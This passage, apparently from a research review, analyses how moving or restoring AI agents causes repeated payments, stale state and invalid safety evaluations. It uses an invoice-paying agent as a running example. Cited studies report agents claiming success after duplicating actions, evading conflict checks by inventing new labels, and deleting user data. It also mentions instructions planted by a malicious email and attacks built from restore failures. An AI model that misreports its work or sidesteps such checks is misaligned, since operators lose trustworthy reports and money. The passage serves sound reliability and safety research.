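We call this the same-state argument. Premise 1 requires strong mobility for every part of the agent, which none of the systems in the previous section provides. Premise 2 holds only if the inputs also match, because a program's behaviour depends on what it reads from its surroundings. For a language model, matching inputs usually fix only the range of likely actions. Premise 3 is true of the old host, but the conclusion follows only if the same action has the same consequences on both hosts. For example, whether paying an invoice is safe depends on whether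 someone has already paid it.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows that premise 2 can fail when the inputs differ. The rocket's guidance unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large to convert. The backup unit failed first, and the active unit, running identical software, shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

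The engineers had reused a design rather than moved a running program, but copying the execution state of an Ariane 4 unit would not have prevented the failure, because the number that overflowed came from the flight itself. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the failure to errors in the software's specification and design. The code was safe only under an assumption about the trajectory, and the unit's specification did not declare the resulting limit. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the others in range. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

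An exact copy of a running program can also be unsafe, because it duplicates state that must be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at Amazon Web Services, which runs customers' programs in small virtual machines. Starting a program can be slow, so the provider can save a machine's memory once the program is ready and clone it whenever a customer needs another. Every clone then starts with its random number generator in the same state. Two clones can produce the same "unique" request identifier, or encrypt different messages with the same key and the same nonce, a number meant to be used only once. Reusing a nonce with the same key breaks the security of common encryption modes.

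In this case, every premise of the same-state argument can be true and its conclusion still false. Uniqueness depends on the number of live copies, and cloning changed that number. One remedy is to wipe the generator's state when the machine is suspended, so that each clone must fetch fresh randomness. The property then holds because some of the execution state does not move. Brooker and colleagues regard a machine restored without cloning as the same machine for practical purposes, but only if the system can rule out any later cloning.

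The same-state argument works for properties that depend only on code and execution state. If the invoice agent's transcript contains an instruction to reject altered bank details, transferring the complete transcript preserves that instruction.

### Why a fresh start does not restore safety

Weak mobility invites the opposite argument, which is attractive to an operator who suspects that something has gone wrong during a long run:

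1. A weak move starts the agent afresh, in the state from which its developers tested it.
2. In those tests, the agent behaved safely.
3. Therefore it will behave safely now.

Premise 1 holds only if the agent's starting data matches the data used in the tests. An agent that starts with a summary of its morning's work is not in the tested state. Premise 2 is useful only if the tests still apply to the current code. The argument also has an unstated premise that the agent's surroundings are the same as when the tests began.

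*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how a US stockbroker made a software fault worse on 1 August 2012 by returning to earlier code. Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still present on the eighth server. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg began sending trades to the market without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

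The old software had once worked, but two of its dependencies had changed. The flag on incoming orders now had a new meaning. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that counted completed shares, which Power Peg had relied on to stop, without retesting Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars. The SEC found that removing the new code made matters worse, but did not quantify the added damage separately. The reasoning behind a fresh start failed here, even though no program moved between machines.

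In Knight's case, both the code and its surroundings had changed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent's earlier state is sound. An agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint before asking for approval. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to a supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider a different supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may repeat steps that were acceptable the first time, asking for approval again or buying a second laptop.

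Zheng and colleagues solve this with an execution record that the agent cannot alter and that a restore doesn't erase. The record must link past calls and authorizations as well as list them, because otherwise the system cannot determine whether a new request to approve "purchase 42" repeats the earlier action or begins another.

A fresh start helps when the danger is in the discarded state. If a malicious email has planted instructions in the agent's transcript, starting with an empty transcript removes them, unless they have also reached the agent's files or starting data.

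### Past results, present judgements and predictions

Both arguments are appealing largely because they treat a statement about the past as if it described the present. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hotel booking. After a cancellation, "The service reported a confirmed booking at time t" is still true, but "The booking is confirmed" is not, even though the stored record has not changed.

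Facts that an agent recorded before a move may change during it. How far the agent can still rely on a record depends on how the fact can change. A log of past responses can only grow, so its existing entries remain true. A temporary hotel reservation has a known expiry time, so the agent can rely on it if it resumes before then. If other people can withdraw money from a shared account up to an agreed limit, the agent has to leave enough margin for those withdrawals. Charges for a metered service rise with time, so a longer move needs a larger margin. An airline can cancel a flight without notice, so the agent must be able to cope whether or not the flight has been cancelled.

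A judgement can also expire without any change in the list of authorizations. In the system Zheng and colleagues describe, a restored agent may reuse an existing approval. This adds no authorization, but it moves the agent past the approval step, where a change of plan that was safe before may be unsafe. The checker's verdict therefore applies only to the record it examined, and the system has to check again before acting.

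A prediction of what the agent will do on the new host, based on the company's test results, survives the move only if there is also reason to think that the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. The results are past events, so the move can't change them, but it can invalidate the inference drawn from them.

The invoice agent has properties of all these kinds:

| Property | Kind of statement | Main dependencies |
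|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the sixth invoice | Past result | Past events |
| The agent refused altered invoices in tests | Past result | Past events |
| The agent's credential reaches only the company's payments account | Present judgement | Bindings |
| The monitor checks every payment before it goes out | Present judgement | Host, bindings |
| The agent has 3,800 euros left to spend today | Present judgement | Past events, host, live copies |
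| The agent will refuse an altered invoice | Prediction | Code and weights, execution state, bindings |
| Nobody will pay the sixth invoice twice | Prediction | Past events, execution state, live copies |

The company cannot yet confirm the 3,800 euro figure, even for the old host. If the bank received the request for the sixth invoice, only 2,400 euros remain.

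## What goes wrong when saved execution state is resumed

In a strong move, the system saves the agent's state, sends the copy to another host, and restores it there. A rollback, in which an operator returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, also saves and restores state. Researchers have tested rollback in AI agents far more than they have tested moves, so most of the evidence about moves comes from agents that stayed on one machine.

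A rollback deliberately returns the agent to an earlier state, but a move need not. Suppose an operator stops an agent between two actions, saves its state, and restores it on another host a minute later. The checkpoint includes everything the agent has done, so the agent has no reason to repeat anything. It can still lack something the checkpoint left out, or rely on facts that changed during the transfer or were true only of the old host. These failures can affect any strong move. Repeating a payment, or remaking a decision with a different result, requires a checkpoint older than the agent's last action.

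Operators can easily resume an agent from an out-of-date checkpoint. Agent frameworks save only at certain points, so an agent that moves after one save and before the next resumes from the earlier one. If the old host crashes, only the last checkpoint remains. Even a checkpoint made at the moment of the move can be out of date if a tool call was in progress, because the call may take effect after the save.

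### Partly restored agents

Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out that a printer cannot take back a character it has printed and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. A recovery system therefore has to assume that the outside world never rolls back.

Wu and colleagues start from the same fact in their model, where a checkpoint may cover only some of an agent's components. These include the conversation, subagents, the tool software and the workspace files, and each changes at its own pace. If K is the set of covered components, then after a restore at time t the agent resumes from

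X = (sᵢ for each i in K, ρⱼ for each j outside K, Wₜ)

where sᵢ is the saved state of a covered component, ρⱼ is whatever state an uncovered component happens to be in, and Wₜ is the state of the outside world at the time of the restore. An uncovered component may have kept running, in which case ρⱼ is newer than the checkpoint. If it restarted, ρⱼ may be older. The parts of X can therefore come from different times, even though the system has restored every saved item correctly.

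Rolling an agent back on one machine leaves the components that the checkpoint doesn't cover in place, so they are often newer than the checkpoint. On a new host, those components are usually missing or in their initial state, so a moved agent tends to resume with progress that its surroundings don't reflect.

Execution continuity, the requirement that a recovered agent fit some valid history without a rollback, can fail in two ways. The restored state may be a combination that no uninterrupted run could have produced, as in the earlier example of the misplaced malware scan. Or the restored state may be valid but allow a next step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as a second payment on a one-time approval. Both failures can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the restoring software works correctly.

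### Five ways for a restore to fail

Wu and colleagues derive five failure modes from the model. One is incomplete coverage, where the checkpoint omits state that later work depends on. For example, an agent checks a deployment manifest (a file of settings for releasing software), and its saved state records that the file is valid. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template. The agent then releases software using a manifest that nobody has checked. The same failure can happen in any move that doesn't carry the whole agent.

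A checkpoint can also contain all the right parts but combine versions saved at different times. Suppose an agent fixes a vulnerable file, tests it, and records that the tests passed. If the system restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the fix, the agent may submit the vulnerable version without testing it again. A move can cause this if the operator copies the conversation and the files separately while the agent is working. Stopping the agent before saving, as Wactorz does, prevents this mismatch as long as everything else that writes to the files stops too.

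External state mismatch occurs when the outside world changes after an agent's state is saved, making the saved state inaccurate. For example, an agent might save a list of employees who are allowed to receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company before the agent resumes, the agent may still send that person documents. A slower transfer leaves more time for such changes.

Changing hosts adds another source of mismatch. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions that made agents' saved state depend on outside context. The most frequent was "now", with 222 uses, while "this environment" appeared 87 times and "here" 39 times. Even an instantaneous move can change what "this environment" and "here" refer to. Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact times, versions and object names instead.

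Divergent replay can occur only when an agent resumes from a checkpoint saved before a decision it has already made. Suppose an agent that releases software runs a random sample of tests and finds a defect, but fails before saving the result. After a restore, it draws a different sample, finds nothing wrong and releases the software. Each restore creates another chance that the tests will miss the defect. A person's approval of one plan may also remain usable after the restored agent has chosen a different one.

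The last problem is external effects that the saved state doesn't record. This requires either an older checkpoint or a call that was unfinished at the time of the save. For example, a cloud provider creates a credential at an agent's request, but the agent fails before saving the credential's identifier. The restored agent requests another credential and uses that one, while the first remains active and untracked.

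### How often the failures occurred

To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on each of the five checkpoint systems described earlier, 1,735 executions in all. Of the tasks, 241 were terminal jobs such as software engineering and system configuration, and 106 involved operating systems, databases or a simulated household. In each run they restored a random checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and repeated the later work where necessary. To test for divergent replay, they ran that later work three times. They used language models to analyse the runs, then labelled every case by hand. About 99% of the failures identified by the models were real, and the models missed almost none.

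The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred at least once, with each system's share calculated from the published counts.

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
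| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B's whole-machine snapshots had no failures of internal state, because they capture the sandbox's files and memory together. That result covers only state inside the sandbox. Hermes and Cline had the inconsistent checkpoints because they can restore files and conversation to different points. Half of the E2B runs still took a different path when repeated, because a snapshot does not determine what the model generates next.

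The rates do not apply equally to moves. A random checkpoint usually has work after it, which the agent then repeats. An agent that moves straight after a save has little or nothing to repeat, so the 67.7% rate for divergent replay is a poor guide to carefully timed moves. The 67.2% rate for incomplete state is more relevant, because incomplete state depends mainly on what the checkpoint covers. The true rate for moves may be higher, since a file outside the checkpoint would be missing on a new host, whereas on the old machine it caused no failure if it had not changed.

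Wu and colleagues also counted state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so many of the recorded failures may be ordinary malfunctions rather than breaches. But the researchers built attacks from a sample of 30 confirmed failures, and all 30 worked.

The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is low mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects outside the test machine. Nearly every task has such effects when an agent's job is to pay invoices or send emails.

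### Why neither order of acting and recording is safe

An agent can try to avoid unrecorded effects by choosing whether to record an action before or after taking it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. In every run, they forced a failure between recording and acting, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

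| Order | What can go wrong | Failures in 96 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | The agent repeats an action it has already taken | 90 |
| Record, then act | The agent skips an action it never took | 93 |

These figures show that neither order closes the gap. They don't show how often an interruption would land there by chance, because the failure always fell in the gap. Unlike a crash, a planned move lets the operator wait for the current call to return and for the harness to save the result, but that doesn't help if the call never returns.

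Distributed systems researchers call this the output commit problem. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent the output. One solution is to log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and replay the log after a failure. The program then passes through the same states and sends the same output again.

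An agent's most important unpredictable event is the model's own output, and a harness can log that too. If the harness saves the exact tool call before sending it, the new host can resend that call instead of generating a new one with the model. The saved call also lets the harness mark an action as "attempted, result unknown", which neither order in the experiment allowed for. But resending is safe only if the receiving service can recognise the call as a repeat.

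### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an account limit to 500 euros is idempotent, but paying 500 euros is not. An idempotency key makes operations like the payment safe to retry. The client attaches this unique label to a request, and the server uses it to recognise later attempts at the same operation.

Stripe, a payments company, offers such keys. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the server saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result whenever the key arrives again. If the amount or any other parameter has changed, the server returns an error. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and the server treats a request with a deleted key as new.

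Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers whose programs may restart between attempts to store the idempotency key and send it with every attempt. If the result is still unknown after 24 hours, they should find out what happened to the original request instead of retrying with the old key or a new one. (A newer version of Stripe's API has a 30-day window.) An agent whose machine is stopped for a weekend would miss the 24-hour deadline.

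An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if both attempts use the same key. An ordinary program that follows Stripe's advice reads the stored key and sends the same request again. A restored agent may instead have the model rewrite the request, and the model may generate a new key. The bank then receives two valid payment requests with different keys.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, produced this failure with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent had to transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer that reused a reference. After the bank had carried out the transfer, the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before it. The agent paid again under a new reference in all 10 trials with a restore, and never paid twice in 10 trials without one.

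The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but 10 trials with one model and one kind of task are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. The design also made the result likely, because the agent generated the reference as a random identifier after the checkpoint, and a second one was practically certain to differ. Eliminating rounding differences in graphics chips, on which Zheng, Yang and colleagues put much of the blame, would not have recovered the unsaved identifier.

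Zheng, Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with single-use approvals. If an agent uses an approval token and then returns to a checkpoint from before the use, it holds the token again and has no record of having used it. When the approval server checked only that the token was genuine, it accepted the reused token in both attempts. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. The researchers also cite a bug report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a database from a snapshot.

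Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring differences in request identifiers and times. If the new call had the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the old result without acting again. If the purpose differed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work, and it would warn the agent about credentials that had already been used. The researchers have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived.

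There is little other work on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, classified 435 works and found any rollback mechanism in only 27.

### Who should choose the key

Harmful repeats also occur when no saved state is restored. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which agents wrote code to operate simulated apps, mostly for shopping. They looked for cases where a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect and the agent then carried on. Of 143 such cases, 30 led to harm. After adjusting for how they sampled the runs, they estimate the rate at about 25% (95% interval: 16% to 34%).

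These agents still had their conversation and had not moved, so a perfect strong move would not have protected them. In 20 of the 30 cases the agent duplicated something. In the other 10 it deleted a user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Most of the models were old or small, and one small model accounted for more than half the cases, so the rate for current frontier models could be quite different.

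Trofimov and Novikov then required that same small model to label each operation, so that their software could recognise repeats. This made little difference. The agent did harm in 6 of 17 test cases without the labels, in 5 with them, and in 7 when all unlabelled changes were blocked. The model tended to give a repeated operation a new label. In a separate set-up where the researchers had assigned the original labels, the software reported three conflicts with work already done, and each time the model got around the conflict by choosing another label. They also cite Rubicon, a study of agents after crashes, which found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

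The most capable models handled idempotency keys much better in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026). Li tested nine models, most of them recent, on simulated business tasks in which requests timed out, arrived late or arrived twice. When every service accepted keys, four models attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault. Agents retried a delayed request under its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both caused a duplicate.

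These agents also kept their transcripts, so the original key was still in the model's context when it retried. Moving the full transcript should preserve this advantage if the harness saved the request before the interruption. A summary might omit the key, and a checkpoint taken before the request can't contain it.

The harness can avoid relying on the model by creating the key itself. One published method, in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), calculates it from four things:

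k = hash(agent identity, type of action, content of the request, time period)

A hash function always gives the same short code for the same input, so two identical requests from one agent in the same period have the same key. A move could change three of the four inputs. The new host may give the agent a new identity, the model may word the request differently, and the time period may end during the move. Any one of these changes would give the old payment a new key.

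Basing keys only on content would remove two of those problems but create another. When Trofimov and Novikov checked their 30 harmful cases, content-based keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them, depending on which details counted. But in 30 cases, most of them harmless, the same keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent may have to put a product back into a cart after emptying it. Similarly, a company may owe the same supplier the same amount twice. A better key comes from the object of the operation, such as the shopping cart ID that Stripe suggests.

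### Checking before trying again

An agent without a key can ask the service whether the first attempt succeeded. This works well if the action has finished and only the reply was lost. In that situation, the six strongest models in Li's main experiment caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes.

If the first request was still on its way, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request also took effect. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can prevent duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. In a simulation with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a system that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes.

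Being able to check sometimes made duplication more likely. Agents duplicated 28% of the actions they could look up immediately, but only 13% of those they could not look up at all. When they had no way of checking, the stronger models usually asked a human operator. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so an operator can't rely on the final report to reveal the duplication.

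The delay matters in a move because the old host may have sent a request just before it stopped. If the new host starts quickly, the agent may check the bank's records before that request has reached them. The bank may also send its reply to the old host. Wu and colleagues' checkpoints omit messages in transit unless a framework has saved them as part of a component. An operator planning a move has to find out where those messages will go.

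### What frameworks run again

The software that restores an agent may not correctly identify which steps are finished. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks without a language model, so that any difference came from the framework alone. Using a log of effects kept outside the framework, Khan found that no two frameworks behaved alike.

LangGraph did not repeat finished work when it resumed after a planned pause, such as a wait for human approval. After a crash, it ran a finished task again even though the result was already on disk, so an operator who moves an agent by killing its process may cause finished tasks to run twice. LlamaIndex Workflows, another framework, repeats part of a step after one kind of pause, and its developers warn users to make that part safe to run twice. The framework pydantic-graph would not resume after a crash in the middle of a step,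 which avoided duplicate work but also stopped the work.

In the version of CrewAI that Khan tested, one workflow type ran a completed step again after restoring a checkpoint, although CrewAI's developers state that a restored run continues "without re-running completed work". The workflow had rebuilt its data from the initial values, so its counter ended on the correct number, and only a log kept outside the workflow showed that the step had taken effect twice. Checking that an agent's state looks right after a move would not have caught this error.

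### The invoice agent under both moves

The company's invoice agent has paid five invoices, totalling 6,200 euros, and may have paid the sixth. Suppose the bank accepts idempotency keys, but the agent generates a new one for each request it writes. If the old agent has stopped for good and the new agent does not check the bank's records first, the outcome depends on what reaches the new host.

| Move | What arrives | First five invoices | Sixth invoice |
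|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Full state, including the unfinished request and its key | Not repeated | The harness resends the same request, and the bank pays once |
| Strong | Full state except the unfinished request | Not repeated | Paid twice if the bank received the first request |
| Strong | A checkpoint from just before the fifth payment | The fifth is paid again | Paid twice if the bank received the first request |
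| Weak | Fresh start with a list of the five payments | Not repeated | Paid twice if the bank received the first request |
| Weak | Fresh start with no record of payments | All five are paid again | Paid twice if the bank received the first request |

A weak move with an accurate list of payments does as well as a strong move that has lost the unfinished request, and better than a strong move from an old checkpoint. A weak move without the list is the worst case, because the new agent could pay the first five invoices again and cost the company 6,200 euros even before it reaches the sixth. Whether this happens depends partly on how the agent gets the approvals. If it can look them up in a separate system, it will find five approved invoices and no record of its own that it has paid them. If it has to ask the manager again, the manager may notice the repeated requests.

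The company could prevent all these duplicates by having the harness derive each key from the invoice number. Any agent handling the sixth invoice would then send the same key, even if it had no history. If the model worded the payment reference differently the second time, a bank with Stripe's rules would return an error instead of paying again. The harness would then have to check the original payment and not let the model try another key.

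This protection depends on the bank and on a stable invoice number, so it survives a strong or weak move equally well. But it expires. If the bank follows Stripe's 24-hour rule and the company stops the agent on Friday evening, an agent that resumes on Monday could pay the sixth invoice again under the same key. Someone would have to check the bank's records for Friday's payment before the agent resumes.

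## Whether evaluation results still apply after a move

The company tested its invoice agent on the old machine and started each run from scratch. It now has to decide how far those results apply to an agent that has moved to a new machine halfway through its work.

An evaluation runs an agent many times and counts how often something happens, such as a solved task or a broken rule. Every run uses a particular model, harness, set of tools and host, which together form a configuration c. Every run also begins in some starting state s, which the testers draw from a range of possible states, μ. In the company's tests, μ was an empty transcript plus one made-up invoice. If v(s, c) is the probability that a run from s breaks the rule, the evaluation estimates

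r(c, μ) = the average of v(s, c) over starting states drawn from μ.

The estimate applies to the configuration and range of starting states that were evaluated. Extending it to others requires a further argument, which depends on what the move changes.

| Part of the test | After a strong move | After a weak move |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same, if the new host loads or calls the same version | Same, on the same condition |
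| Harness | Must be close enough to the old version to read the saved state | Can be a newer version or a different program |
| Tools | Same names, perhaps reaching other files or accounts | Same names, perhaps reaching other files or accounts |
| Host | Different | Different |
| Starting state | The middle of a task | A fresh start, plus whatever data the operator sends |

Strong and weak mobility both change the host, and either can leave the model and harness unchanged. The choice between them mostly affects the agent's starting state.

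### More memory, higher scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, has the clearest measurements of how a host affects test results. When the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

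The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had guaranteed each run that amount and killed any run that exceeded it, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's hosting provider let runs exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from the recommended amount to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

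| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 times the recommended amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No change beyond chance (p = 0.40) |
| From 3 times to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| Whole range | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, they helped the agent solve tasks. Successes rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so even if every prevented crash became a success, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from something else. On one statistics task, some models first installed many Python libraries, which worked under a generous limit but ended the run under a tight one before the agent wrote any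 of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

The Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0 of the benchmark. They ran the tasks with ample headroom, chose settings that no longer affected the scores, and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. They also introduced a numbering rule based on how each kind of update affects old results. If an update changes only documentation or similar details, the old results stand. If it changes the grading, testers must grade the old runs again. If it changes the tasks, the tools or the agent's resources, they must run the agent again. Under this rule, a company that moves an agent to a machine with a different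 memory limit needs new runs.

Both benchmarks measure capability. A tight resource limit could prevent harm or cause it, and Anthropic measured neither effect. A host with too little memory might kill the invoice agent before it pays a fraudulent invoice, and a test that counts only fraudulent payments would record a safe run. On a larger machine, the same agent might complete the payment. A tight limit could also cause harm by stopping the agent between sending a payment and recording it.

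### A different harness

For safety tests, there is better evidence about harnesses than about hardware. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026, revised in October) gave the same questions to six models in four set-ups. In the first, the model answered directly. In the ReAct set-up, it alternated between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent set-up, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise. In the map-reduce set-up, the model split the question into parts, separate calls (the "workers") answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

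The questions came from four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers. The table gives the share of safe answers when each model answered directly, and the change in percentage points under each harness.

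| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

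Gringras decided beforehand to treat an average change of less than 2 points as no practical difference. ReAct and multi-agent met that criterion, but map-reduce lost 6.4 to 8.1 points (95% interval), or about one additional unsafe answer in every 14.

The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, while results on the refusal benchmark improved by 8.4 points. Average sycophancy scores hardly moved, but on the same questions Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average effect of map-reduce was therefore not enough to predict whether either model's score would rise or fall.

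Much of the map-reduce loss came from the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras traced 150 of these splits and found options in half of the original inputs, but in at most 4% of the inputs at any worker position. The final call still received the whole question, but it had to pick an option based on answers the workers had written without the options.

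To measure how much the missing options mattered, Gringras gave them back to every worker and told the workers to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions each on bias and truthfulness. The published counts add up to 854 safe or correct answers out of 1,000 when the models were asked directly, 681 under ordinary map-reduce, and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The share ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to zero for Llama 4. Because the workers' instructions also changed, the 60% is not purely an effect of format.

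A separate experiment with five models compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Scores on the open-ended versions were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the grading. Either way, a company that used the multiple-choice version before a move and the open-ended version after it could see the sycophancy score change by about 20 points even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

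Small differences between harnesses can also matter. In another of Gringras's experiments, the harness always made four calls, and only its instructions varied. Telling the model to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2.3 to 22.0 points, depending on the model, often because the model answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Two implementations of the same map-reduce design also gave different results. On 50 questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's version and 4 points under one built with LangChain, in which the workers also saw the original question.

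An operator avoids these problems by reinstalling the same harness with the same prompts. Upgrading the harness during the move, or giving the work to several agents instead of one, creates a new configuration that needs testing.

These benchmarks ask a model questions, but the invoice agent takes actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about described situations are weak evidence of what an agent built on it will do, because the agent receives messier inputs, has many more possible actions and changes its surroundings as it acts. They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents. Gringras's results show that a harness can change measured safety a great deal, but not how much it would change the rate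 at which an agent pays fraudulent invoices.

### Compressed models and other providers

When a smaller machine doesn't have room for the original model, operators often use a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They may think of this as the same model, and the usual quality checks may support that view.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed and uncompressed versions of six small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and format, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. These losses ranged from about 12 points to 68, with the largest in a compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by 8 points.

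Mild compression, to roughly eight, six or five bits per weight, changed refusals by less than 3 points, according to the language model that served as the main judge. At four bits, the effect depended on the compression method, so an operator can infer little about safety from a "four-bit" label. One common four-bit format also stayed under 3 points, but two others, AWQ and GPTQ, changed refusals by more than 50 points in some models. Of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, 7 kept stable quality but had a large loss of refusals.

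*Silent Alarm* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that compression also sometimes makes a model refuse more often, and that moderate four-bit compression can preserve or even improve trustworthiness. None of Kadadekar's models was close to frontier size, so the figures may be quite different for frontier models. To catch changes in refusal behaviour, the operator only has to run the refusal tests alongside the quality tests.

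Changing the inference provider, the company that runs the model, could also change behaviour even if the weights stay the same, because a provider may add its own filters, instructions and limits. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research questions to 18 models and found that the provider was a strong predictor of refusals, even after allowing for the kind of task and its level of risk. It suggests that the whole access path, not only the weights, explains this. But most developers serve their own models, so comparing providers largely means comparing models too. Separating the two effects would require running the same safety tests on the same weights through several providers.

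Gringras's study accidentally ran a version of that experiment by accessing Gemini 3 Pro through three routes. The scoring program could not read 3.0% of the multiple-choice answers from one route, which limited answer length, compared with 0.6% from the other two. The main analysis counted unreadable answers as unsafe, so the length limit made the model appear slightly less safe. Another 2,000 answers turned out to have come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras excluded them. An operator who doesn't check which model answered could attribute one model's behaviour to another.

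### Telling a change from chance

Suppose the company repeats its tests on the new host and the score drops by 3 points. The move may have caused the drop, or the same agent's score may vary that much between runs.

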